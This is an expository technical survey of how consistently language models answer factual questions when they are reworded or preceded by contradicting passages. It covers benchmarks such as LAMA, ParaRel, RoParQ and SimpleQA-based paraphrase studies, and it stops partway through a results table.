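# Consistency of Language Models' Factual Answers Across Rewording and Conflicting Context

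## Stored facts, reworded questions and conflicting passages

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It can answer many factual questions without a document in the prompt by using its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are learned in training and stay fixed afterwards. Researchers have two main ways to test how stable such an answer is. They can reword the question and check whether the answer stays the same, or they can add a passage that contradicts the answer to the prompt and check which answer the model gives.

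### From a prompt to an answer

The prompt is everything the model receives as input. Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token *i* | prompt) = exp(*z_i*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*)

Here *z_i* is the score of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Vassar's introductory lecture *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) describes training as learning to guess the next word in existing text. The training procedure adjusts the weights so that the word that actually follows gets a higher probability next time.

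To produce an answer, a decoding rule picks one token from the network's probability distribution, the program adds it to the end of the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the next token. Teaching material from Stanford treats question answering as a case of this process, where the question is the text so far and the answer is its continuation.

Deterministic decoding, also called greedy decoding, always takes the most probable next token. Users request it by setting the "temperature", a number that divides the scores before the softmax, to zero. Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. If a model gives one city a probability of 0.60 and another 0.30, two samples from the same prompt will disagree more than half the time. To measure the effect of rewording, a researcher must therefore either use deterministic decoding or sample many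 answers to each wording.

Turning off random sampling does not quite make a model's answers repeatable in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to how servers process requests in batches. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add a list of numbers can slightly change the total. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order of the additions. Two identical prompts can therefore produce slightly different scores for the candidate tokens, which is enough to change the answer when two tokens are almost level.

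### One fact in four wordings

Suppose a lens maker called Varnholt Optics has its headquarters in Graz. (The company and every number below are invented.) Several web pages in a model's training data place it there, while an old trade directory lists it under Linz. Training on the web pages raises the probability of "Graz" after words like "Varnholt Optics, based in", and training on the directory slightly raises the probability of "Linz". For now, saying that a fact is stored in the weights means only that the network makes the right name probable without a document to draw on. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the term parametric knowledge for what a model acquires in training and carries in its weights. A model's stored answer, also called its "parametric answer" or "closed-book answer", is the answer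 it gives from its weights when the prompt supplies no passage.

Describing a language model's facts as "stored" can be misleading, because the word suggests a filing system. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) contrasts language models with well-designed databases, where every query about a fact draws on a single source of truth. Two ways of asking such a database for the capital of France must both return Paris. Language models do not guarantee this consistency, because each new wording is a new input for which the network computes a new distribution.

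The first kind of test exploits this by using paraphrases, which are rewordings that ask for the same information and so have the same correct answer. Under deterministic decoding, the invented model might respond as follows.

| Wording | Answer | P(Graz) | P(Linz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which city does Varnholt Optics have its headquarters? | Graz | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| What is the headquarters city of Varnholt Optics? | Graz | 0.55 | 0.33 |
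| The headquarters of Varnholt Optics are in the city of | Linz | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Varnholt Optics has its head office in which city? | Graz | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Three of the four answers agree. Consistency is this kind of agreement among answers to paraphrases of a question. Benchmarks score it, often by comparing the answers in pairs. Consistency is separate from correctness. If the company had been in Linz all along, the three answers of Graz would still agree, but they would all be wrong.

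Graz's probability is only 0.11 lower with the third wording than with the fourth, but the answer changes because the two cities' probabilities were already fairly close. If a model gave Graz a probability of 0.95, the same drop would not change its answer, so a reader would see the shift only in the probabilities.

Does this model know where Varnholt Optics is? Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer a pair of definitions that split the question in two. They sample eight responses to each question and take as its grade *g(q)* the share of correct ones among those that a grader can mark right or wrong. A model *encodes* a fact *f* if it passes at least one of a set of easy tasks *E_f*, which recreate the setting in which the model probably met the fact in training, for example by giving the source text up to the point where the name appears:

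there is a *q* in *E_f* with *g(q)* > 0.5

It *knows* the fact only if it passes every question in a second set *Q_f*:

for all *q* in *Q_f*, *g(q)* > 0.5

The second set contains two phrasings of the direct question and two of the reverse question, which gives the answer and asks for the subject. The hypothetical model would answer the third wording correctly in about 41% of samples. If that wording belonged to *Q_f*, the model would not count as knowing the fact, however well it encoded it. The definition of knowing therefore requires a model to handle rewording, and failing on a single phrasing is enough to disqualify it.

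*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) argues that a wrong answer under deterministic decoding doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the fact. The correct name may have a small probability and rank below the top answer, which is all that deterministic decoding shows.

### The same question after a passage

The second kind of test keeps the question the same and changes what comes before it. For example, the first wording could be preceded by the sentence "Varnholt Optics employs 400 people at its headquarters in Salzburg." The context is everything in the prompt besides the question, whether it is a retrieved document, an earlier turn of conversation or, as here, a line that an experimenter wrote. The supplied answer is the one that the passage supports, in this case Salzburg, whether the passage is true or false. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses a prompt that states that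 the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital.

The model's weights do not change when it processes the passage. The same network runs the same calculation on a longer input, which produces a different distribution. Removing the sentence restores the old distribution. The model has not learned that the company is in Salzburg in the way it learned Graz during training, so the next user, whose prompt lacks the sentence, gets an answer based on the weights alone.

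The response may be Graz or Salzburg. It may also mention both cities, or decline to choose, which is an abstention. But here too the distribution can move a long way under an unchanged answer. Suppose that the passage has this effect:

| | Graz | Linz | Salzburg | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Passage and question | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

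Deterministic decoding returns Graz both times, and an experimenter who looks only at the answer will record that the passage had no effect. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) proposes a persuasion score that would pick the effect up. It measures how far a context *c* shifts the distribution over answers *a* to a question *q*:

ψ = Σ_a P(*a* | *c*, *q*) · ln [ P(*a* | *c*, *q*) / P(*a* | *q*) ]

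The score is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A score of zero means the context did not change the distribution. For the table above, the score is about 0.74 when "anything else" is counted as one answer.

As Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, this number shows that probability has moved but not where. A passage about Salzburg that made the model favour Linz would also score as persuasive. The paper's measure takes the distance between the model's distribution and a target answer without the context, and subtracts the distance with the context. In the simplest version, where all wrong answers count as equally wrong, the score is the gain in the target's probability, here 0.35 − 0.02 = 0.33. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that the context moved the model away from the target.

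### Three kinds of conflict

The literature treats both tests as cases of "knowledge conflict". The division that later papers cite comes from a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, which has three categories:

- **Context-memory conflict.** The context contradicts what the model has in its weights. The passage supports Salzburg and the stored answer is Graz.
- **Inter-context conflict.** Pieces of the context contradict one another. A search returns two documents, one of which puts Varnholt Optics in Salzburg and the other in Vienna.
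- **Intra-memory conflict.** The model gives differing responses to inputs that mean the same and differ in form. The four wordings above, with their three answers of Graz and one of Linz, are an example.

The first two definitions describe contradictions between sources, which a reader can check by comparing the sources directly. The third, intra-memory conflict, is within the network, and nobody can compare two regions of a network that way. The survey therefore identifies it by its main symptom, inconsistent answers to equivalent questions. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) likewise describes detecting inconsistency within a model by paraphrasing the query and checking whether the answers diverge.

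Other authors include the cause in their definition. Augenstein defines intra-memory conflict as the result of training data that represent a fact in contradictory ways. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, create such contradictions deliberately. They write short biographies of fictional people, give 1,000 of those people a second biography that differs from the first in one detail, such as the university, and train a model further on all the biographies.

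Disagreement across paraphrases is the usual sign of a conflict inside memory, and a useful one, but it does not prove that the training data conflicted. Xu and colleagues name two other sources of inconsistent answers. One is the randomness of sampling. The other is knowledge editing, a family of techniques that alter a few weights to change a single fact. The change may take hold under one phrasing and fail under another. Consistent answers do not prove that the training data agreed, either. A model could have learned both Graz and Linz from its training data and still answer Graz to every paraphrase, as long as Graz stayed slightly more probable.

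The two tests also belong together because a context-memory conflict needs a stored answer for the passage to contradict, and the paraphrases show that a model may have more than one. A passage that places the company in Linz would contradict the invented model's stored answer under the first wording but match it under the third. An experimenter who used only the third wording would see the model answer Linz but could not tell whether the passage had affected the answer.

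Papers in this field often say that a passage contradicts the model's beliefs. *Task Matters* (2025), for instance, describes the survey's third category as "inconsistent parametric beliefs". "Belief" can serve here as a working term for a tendency to answer in a certain way. Saying that the model believes Varnholt Optics is in Graz then means that it tends to answer Graz, without implying anything about understanding or conviction. Whether the word applies in a stronger sense, and by what criteria, is a question to examine after the evidence.

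### Where the tests matter in use

Many assistants now search the web or a company's files before they answer, and place what they find in the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Augenstein explains that it is used because the information in a model's weights is incomplete and goes out of date, and retraining is expensive. Fouilhé and colleagues give an example from football. Argentina were the men's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model whose training data end before that match has the old answer in its weights. If the prompt includes a sentence about the final, the model should answer from that sentence instead.

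Whether a model should follow a passage that contradicts its stored knowledge depends on why the two conflict. Xu and colleagues identify two main causes. The stored fact may be out of date, in which case the model should follow the passage. Or the passage may contain misinformation, published by accident or planted by an attacker for the search tool to find, in which case the model should not follow it. The wording may not show which cause applies. A sentence saying that Varnholt Optics moved to Salzburg last spring would read the same whether the move was real or invented. A model has to follow some passages for the search to be useful, but following all of them would make it easy to deceive.

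How closely a model should follow the context also depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues note that a summary of a news article should keep to what the article contains, whereas a critique of its objectivity may require outside knowledge. So a high rate of following the context can be judged good or bad only if one knows what the user wanted.

Rewording matters because people ask the same question in different words. Two employees of the same firm may word a question about Varnholt Optics differently, get different cities as answers, and never notice the discrepancy. A careful user might check an answer by rewording the question. If the two answers differ, the user knows that at least one is wrong, but learns less if they agree, because a model can repeat the same mistake under every wording.

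## Testing facts with fixed sentence templates

The first large tests of stored facts used fill-in-the-blank statements instead of questions. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced the LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) benchmark. Its largest part comes from Wikidata, a public database that holds facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They wrote one template for each of 41 relations, such as "X was born in Y". To test a fact, the subject replaces X and a blank replaces Y. They count the model as knowing the fact if it fills the blank with the right object.

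Fill-in-the-blank statements suited the models of the time. BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018, is trained to predict words hidden at random positions in a text from the words on both sides, so it can fill in the blanks in LAMA's statements without further training. Petroni and colleagues kept only objects that are a single token, so that one prediction gives the whole answer, and had every model rank the same vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens.

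The best model, BERT-large, ranked the right object first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts. It reached 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capital-of, but only 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several correct objects. Always giving each relation's most common answer would have scored 22.0% overall.

Petroni and colleagues knew that another template could give a better or worse score for the same relation, and argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They also masked the object in ten Wikipedia sentences per fact, and found that the rank of the right answer varied least for the two BERT models and one version of ELMo, an older network. Those models were also the most likely to have been trained on those sentences. Petroni and colleagues left the question of how much a model's answers change with the template for later work.

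### How ParaRel rewords a fact

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, took up that question with a benchmark called ParaRel, which gives each relation several templates, or patterns. They built it in four steps:

1. They started from LAMA's single pattern for each relation.
2. They added patterns from LPAQA, an automatically produced collection, and left out those that were not correct paraphrases.
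3. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known triple, and extracted patterns from them by hand.
4. They wrote further paraphrases themselves.

Two more experts then corrected the patterns and discarded any they could not agree on. This left 328 patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation. In a sample of 100 pattern pairs, the most common change was a synonym (41 pairs), as in "X died in Y" and "X expired at Y". Ten pairs differed in tense.

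As a check, graduate students judged 156 pairs intended as paraphrases and 61 control pairs that were not. Their judgements matched the intended label for 95.5% of the paraphrase pairs and 98.3% of the control pairs. These figures may be slightly too high, because Elazar and colleagues asked the students to reconsider any pair where their answer differed from the label.

ParaRel limits a model's answers to a list of all the correct objects in the data for that relation. Without the list, BERT might complete a statement about where a series first aired with "tv", which is plausible but doesn't name a network. ParaRel also scores consistency only on relations where each subject should have one correct object, such as place of birth. For "shares border with", a model could name Albania as Greece's neighbour under one pattern and Bulgaria under another, and both answers would be correct. This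 restriction leaves 31 relations. Elazar and colleagues ran the same calculation on the other seven but called the result determinism, because different answers there need not contradict each other.

### Scoring one fact with four patterns

For a fact with *n* patterns, let *a_k* be the candidate that the model ranks first under pattern *k*. ParaRel compares every pair of patterns, of which there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2:

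consistency = Σ_{k<l} same(*a_k*, *a_l*) / [ *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ]

The function "same" equals 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The example below uses the invented lens maker again. Its first two patterns follow ParaRel's wording, including the odd singular "headquarter", and the other two are made up in the same style.

| Pattern | Top candidate |
|---|---|
| The headquarter of Varnholt Optics is in ___. | Graz |
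| Varnholt Optics is headquartered in ___. | Graz |
| Varnholt Optics, whose headquarters are in ___. | Linz |
| Varnholt Optics has its headquarters in ___. | Graz |

Four patterns make six pairs. The three patterns that return Graz form three matching pairs, and the three pairs that include the Linz pattern do not match. Consistency is 3/6, or 50%, although three of the four answers are the same. A single deviating answer lowers consistency less when there are more patterns. With eight patterns and one deviation, 21 of 28 pairs match, or 75%. For the final score, Elazar and colleagues average over the facts in each relation and then over the relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with many.

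Accuracy is scored separately, using only LAMA's original pattern. If that pattern is the first row of the table and the company is in Graz, the model scores 100% for accuracy. A third, stricter score gives credit only if every pattern returns the correct object, so the model scores zero here. If all four patterns had returned Linz, consistency would have been 100% and both other scores zero. BERT-large was consistent but wrong in this way when it named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under each of three patterns.

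### Results for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and two later masked language models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The last row shows a baseline that always answers with the relation's most common object.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct under every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% |
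| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |
| Most common object | 23.1% | 100.0% | 23.1% |

Even the best model gave different answers for almost four pattern pairs in ten. Scores also varied widely between relations, with BERT-large averaging 92% on capital-of and 44% on owned-by. BERT-large gave different answers for about a fifth of pairs even when the two patterns shared their main words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order.

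On the strict score, RoBERTa-large, with 22.5%, does slightly worse than the rule in the last row, which ignores the subject, and BERT-large is only about six points above that rule. However, BERT-large found the right object for 65.7% of facts under at least one pattern. This supports the argument that one template gives only a lower bound, although a model that gets about eight attempts to pick from a short list will also get some answers right by luck.

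Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT did best because its training data was mostly Wikipedia, while the other two models learned from a much broader mix. *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (2022) offers some indirect support, as BERT's accuracy lead over GPT-2 on LAMA shrank considerably after both models were trained further on the same text.

### Training a model to agree with itself

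Nothing in ordinary training directly rewards a model for giving equal answers to paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss, the number that training tries to make small. They could not use the pairwise score itself, because a slight adjustment to the weights usually leaves the top answer where it was, and the score then gives no sign of which direction is better. They compared the whole probability distributions instead:

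L_c = Σ_{n<m} [ D(*Q_n* ‖ *Q_m*) + D(*Q_m* ‖ *Q_n*) ]

*Q_n* is the model's distribution over the candidates under pattern *n*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same calculation as the persuasion score in the previous section, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. The full loss is λL_c + L_MLM, where L_MLM is BERT's usual penalty for wrong guesses at hidden words and λ sets the weight of L_c.

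They trained BERT-base on three relations and tested it on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%, and the share of facts correct under every pattern from 27.3% to 33.2%. Training on the same patterns without the new term raised consistency to 60.9%, so the term accounts for only part of the gain in consistency.

Dropping the usual penalty and keeping only the new term raised consistency to 80.8% but lowered accuracy to 16.9%. Apparently the easiest way for a model to make its answers agree is to stop distinguishing between subjects, so a consistency score should be reported with an accuracy score. The improved model did no better than the original on reworded questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

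### ParaRel*: model size, retrieval and grammar

ParaRel inherited errors from its source data. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found the Audi R8 listed twice as a product of Audi, once for the racing car and once for the road car. The SNES-CD, a games console, was listed with both Sony and Nintendo as its producer, so the producer relation did not always have one correct object. The team removed every subject that occurred more than once within a relation. They dropped the official-language relation because 280 of its 900 entries were such duplicates. The cleaned version, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

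They used it to test LLaMA, a family of models from Meta that generate text from left to right, and Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieves 20 passages for each prompt before it answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct under every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 75% | 71% | 43% |
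| Atlas-base, no passages | 41% | 60% | 24% |
| Atlas-base, with passages | 80% | 74% | 42% |
| Atlas-large, with passages | 81% | 77% | 47% |

Making LLaMA about nine times larger added only four points of consistency. Atlas-base, with 330 million weights, gained 14 points from its passages and overtook the largest LLaMA. This comparison is loose because the two model families were trained on different data and Atlas was not trained to work without passages. Also, once a passage is in the prompt, the score no longer measures stored answers alone, because the model can take the same name from the passage each time.

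Retrieval varies with the wording. For two paraphrases of a fact, Atlas-base fetched sets of passages that overlapped by only about half. When Hagström and colleagues gave it one relevant set for all the paraphrases, consistency rose from 74% to 79%, but about a fifth of the paraphrase pairs still got different answers. Consistency fell to 61% with passages about a different subject and to 58% with random ones, so fixing the passages helped only when they were relevant.

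Some of the remaining disagreement is associated with awkward grammar. Hagström and colleagues found unidiomatic patterns, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", in six relations. Within those relations, the largest LLaMA gave the same answer for 77% of pairs in which both patterns were natural and 62% of pairs in which one was awkward. Consistency was also lower when the answer fit badly into the sentence, as in "Solar Mass is named after Sun". In the three relations with this problem, the same model's consistency was 68% for answers that fit naturally and 43% for those that didn't. The smallest LLaMA scored similarly, at 66% and 45%.

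Hagström and colleagues argue that a good model should cope with such mild flaws. That seems fair for a wrong preposition, but some templates make the accepted answer ungrammatical.

### Where the templates mislead

LAMA tests citizenship with the pattern "X is Y citizen". *LM-CORE* (2022) describes a case in which the model completed "Harashima is ___ citizen" with "Japanese" and the benchmark marked it wrong because the database has "Japan". *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that BERT-large scored zero with this pattern but 43.58% with "X returned to Y", which does not express citizenship.

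ParaRel's candidate lists prevent errors of this type by ruling out words like "Japanese", but they hide others. A model that would have written something irrelevant must still pick a name from the list and cannot abstain, so the score doesn't show that it had no good answer. The list for the continent relation has only five entries, so uniform random guesses would agree for one pair in five. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the lists make the test easier and that consistency would be lower without them.

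The candidate lists can also cause compatible answers to be counted as disagreements. The candidates for place of birth include both Glasgow and Scotland. Elazar and colleagues say that a city and its country do not contradict each other, yet the scoring counts two answers as equal only if the strings match. Hagström and colleagues identified 12 relations with overlapping candidates. BERT-large was 51% consistent on those relations and 67% on the rest, while Atlas-large showed practically no difference.

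Agreement between templates can be equally misleading when it comes from a common answer. Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, a counterpart to LAMA in which every object of a relation occurs equally often. The five most frequent correct answers covered 7.78% of its items on average, but BERT-large's five most frequent predictions covered 52.18%. The model's accuracy was 16.47% on WIKI-UNI, compared with 30.36% on LAMA. When they also hid the subject, leaving only "___ was born in ___", the distribution of predictions stayed similar for more than half of the relations. If several templates for a relation favour the same common city, a model can therefore look consistent about a person it has learned nothing about. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) shows that the problem also affects accuracy, since always giving the word a template favours earns a noticeable score on LAMA.

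A model may give a consistent and correct answer by inferring it from the subject's name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned the fact, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. The inference is even easier when a product's name includes its manufacturer, as with the Nokia N9. BERT-large's consistency was 81% for facts where the subject and object overlapped in this way, compared with 55% for other facts in the same relations.

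ParaRel's restriction to one correct object also does not work for every relation it kept. A person can have two professions or have worked in several cities. *LM-CORE* points out that LAMA accepts only "poet" for Michelangelo, although "painter" and "architect" are also true. A model that alternates between these answers loses points for consistency even though it has not contradicted itself. ParaRel* removes duplicates, but this catches such cases only when the data list more than one of the answers.

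These templates also fit chat models poorly. A pattern such as "Y, that developed X" puts the blank before the subject. BERT can handle this because it reads both sides, but a model that writes from left to right would have to name the developer before it reached the product. Hagström and colleagues avoided this problem by having LLaMA assign a probability to each candidate and taking the highest, but they caution that fill-in statements suit masked models better. People ask chat models whole questions and get free text back, which may contain two names, a qualification or a refusal. Later benchmarks use whole questions, often paraphrased by another language model. *RoParQ* (2025) tests models such as Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on reworded questions, and *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the models it covers still change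 some answers when the wording changes.

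## Testing facts with freely reworded questions

ParaRel could compare answers as strings because every answer came from a fixed list. Chat models answer whole questions in free text, so the same answer can appear as different strings, such as "The firm is based in Graz" and "Graz, Austria". A test that allows free-text answers therefore needs a way to decide whether two answers agree.

### Comparing answers by meaning

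Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, kept ParaRel's pairwise formula but replaced the exact match with a score for whether two answers agree in meaning. They tried several versions of this score on answers to 3,962 paraphrases of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. One version counts shared words, and another uses a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

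Three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers as consistent or not. The entailment scores correlated best with their labels, at 0.70, compared with 0.32 for scores based on shared words. Counting shared words can be misleading because contradictory answers may differ by only one word, as in "The firm is based in Graz" and "The firm is based in Linz".

Random sampling lowered consistency sharply. By the entailment measure, GPT-3's score fell from 42.5% with deterministic decoding to 32.0% with sampling, and the score of the largest OPT model tested, with 2.7 billion weights, fell from 27.4% to 6.6%. The volunteers' consistency labels had almost no correlation with accuracy.

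### Reworded multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of comparing free-form answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* takes about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, adds five GPT-4o mini paraphrases of each, and gives them to 34 models, keeping the four options in the same order. On average, the models gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70–85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

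Rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking of the models, but most scores fell. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. On MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than with a random mix of wordings, and only one scored lower.

Nobody checked these paraphrases by hand. The paper's main evidence for their quality is that the number of distinct answers models give rises in a regular pattern as more paraphrases are added. But paraphrases that changed the question's meaning would produce the same pattern, so they may account for some of the 15–30%.

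Among models with more than 15 billion weights, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the relation was reversed (−0.51). The paper does not explain why the most "stubborn" models are so often wrong, but its accuracy table suggests a reason. On each of the six benchmarks, six of the small models have accuracies within one percentage point of one another, always between 22% and 27%. This would happen if each of them ignored the question and chose the same option number every time, which would also make them perfectly consistent. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) examines how well agreement indicates correctness in better models by comparing paraphrasing with other signals of confidence.

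*RoParQ* uses three wordings of each multiple-choice question, the original and one paraphrase each from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It shuffles the options into eight orders, so that a model can have a different accuracy for each wording. The benchmark's score, XParaCon, starts from the standard deviation of the three accuracies:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation over all questions)

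A higher score means more consistency, and each additional point means the average spread is half as large. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.186 (a spread of about 0.22) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.428 (about 0.09).

Llama 3.1 8B scores low partly because the benchmark keeps only questions on which that model got all eight orders right under one or two of the wordings but not under all three. Because of this selection, the scores also don't show how often any model would answer inconsistently on ordinary questions.

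*RoParQ* also tries to improve the score by fine-tuning a model to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option still fits. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 2.186 to 2.629. However, only the fine-tuned model's prompt asked for the paraphrase, so the training may not account for the whole gain. The questions were also ones on which the original Llama wavered, so almost any change to the model could be expected to raise its score. On the mathematics questions, Llama's consistency rose but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, while Mistral 7B gained accuracy and lost a little consistency.

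### Building paraphrases that keep the meaning

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, combine free answers with much stricter control of the paraphrases. They tested 13 models on two factual benchmarks, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA (short questions with one correct answer), and on two mathematical ones. Their paraphrases go through four steps:

1. **Generation.** GPT-4.1 mini rewrites the question. Each request includes one cue, which is either structural, such as reordering the clauses or using a synonym, or a tone, such as formal or casual.
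2. **Overlap filter.** They divide the number of words the two questions share by the length of the shorter one, and keep the paraphrase only if the result is below 0.8.
3. **LLM judge.** GPT-4.1 mini then acts as an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies text. It gives a yes or no on whether the two questions are interchangeable.
4. **Entailment both ways.** A smaller inference model must find that the original entails the paraphrase and that the paraphrase entails the original, each with a score of at least 0.75. A paraphrase that adds a condition should fail, because the original does not entail the extra condition.

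The questions "In which city does Varnholt Optics have its headquarters?" and "Varnholt Optics has its head office in which city?" have nine words each and share six. Their overlap is 0.67, so the second would pass the filter.

Five annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the automatic pipeline on 96.9% of the SimpleQA pairs and 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs, but on only 92.4% of the pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

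These are good figures for single pairs, but one faulty paraphrase can make a whole set look inconsistent. If 3% of paraphrases ask something different and each question has eight, about a fifth of the sets will contain at least one faulty paraphrase. Some of that 3% may be annotator mistakes, and a small change of meaning often doesn't change the answer, but the effect could still be noticeable.

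Faghih and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by keeping only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7%. They conclude that their findings hold. The figures barely changed for weak models but changed considerably for strong ones. The share of questions where the original answer differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. The comparison is not exact, because the stricter filter also left slightly fewer paraphrases per question, but faulty paraphrases may explain a third to a half of the small amount of instability these two models showed on GSM8K.

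### What each measure counts

Every model answers with deterministic decoding. For the factual benchmarks, four language models grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade is accepted only if at least three of the four agree, including both GPT models. All the measures use these labels.

Suppose the invented lens maker is in Graz. A model answers "Graz" to the original wording and "Graz", "Linz", "Linz" and "Salzburg" to four paraphrases. The third column below shows how this question would count.

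| Measure | What it counts | Invented question | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Correct in the benchmark's own wording | Correct | 38.3% |
| Average accuracy | Share of wordings with a correct answer | 2 of 5 | 37.4% |
| Majority accuracy | "Correct" is the most common label | Not correct | 38.4% |
| Any-wording accuracy | Correct at least once | Yes | 49.2% |
| Every-wording accuracy | Correct every time | No | 25.0% |
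| Mismatch rate | Original label differs from the most common one | Yes | 13.9% |
| Flip rate, correct to not correct | Of questions first answered correctly, those where the majority label is not "correct" | Flips | 11.3% |
| Flip rate, not correct to correct | Of all other questions, those where the majority label is "correct" | Does not apply | 7.2% |
| Conflicting labels | At least two different labels in the set | Yes | 29.7% |

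In the example, Graz and Linz are tied with two answers each, but the majority label is "incorrect" because the method labels both Linz and Salzburg as incorrect.

### GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA

Rewording barely changes GPT-4.1's average accuracy, which is 37.4% over all wordings and 38.3% for the original questions. However, 29.7% of the question sets contain conflicting labels.

The flip rates explain how accuracy can stay almost the same while many answers change. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly, and 11.3% of those flipped to incorrect, which lowers accuracy by 4.3 points. Of the other 61.7%, 7.2% flipped to correct, which raises it by 4.4 points. These changes nearly cancel, leaving majority accuracy 0.1 points above the original. A company that compared only the two accuracy scores would think the model was stable, even though roughly one question in eleven had switched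 between correct and incorrect.

The figure of 29.7% is hard to reconcile with an appendix, which gives the rate of conflicting labels as 33.9% for questions that GPT-4.1 first answered correctly and 42.1% for the rest. An overall rate can't be lower than both of its parts, and these two imply about 39%. The gap between accuracy on at least one wording and accuracy on every wording is a simpler guide. GPT-4.1 was correct at least once on 49.2% of questions and every time on 25.0%, so for about a quarter of the questions, whether it answered correctly depended on the wording.

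*On Robustness and Reliability* suggests that scores may fall after paraphrasing because models have memorised the wording of benchmark questions. Scores fall more on older benchmarks, which supports this explanation, but the trend rests on six benchmarks and is not statistically significant. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation cannot explain why a model gets some questions right only after rewording.

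They also treat any-wording accuracy as an estimate of the knowledge a model has but fails to retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to reach the right free answer by luck, because thousands of answers are possible. That holds for a blind guess among all the world's cities, but a model that has narrowed the answer to Graz or Linz may well produce each at least once across eight wordings. The argument is weaker still for TruthfulQA, where many questions offer a choice between a well-known myth and its denial. Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study, got 20.4% of those questions right in the original wording and 8.5% right under all wordings. It got 43.1% right under at least one wording, probably partly by luck.

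### When a repeated label looks like stability

Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 95.9% of the original SimpleQA questions. The measure counts repeated "not attempted" labels across rewordings as agreement, so the model appears to be among the most stable, with conflicting labels in only 4.2% of its question sets.

| Model on SimpleQA | Not attempted | Correct | Conflicting labels | Correct answers that flip |
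|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.7% | 38.3% | 29.7% | 11.3% |
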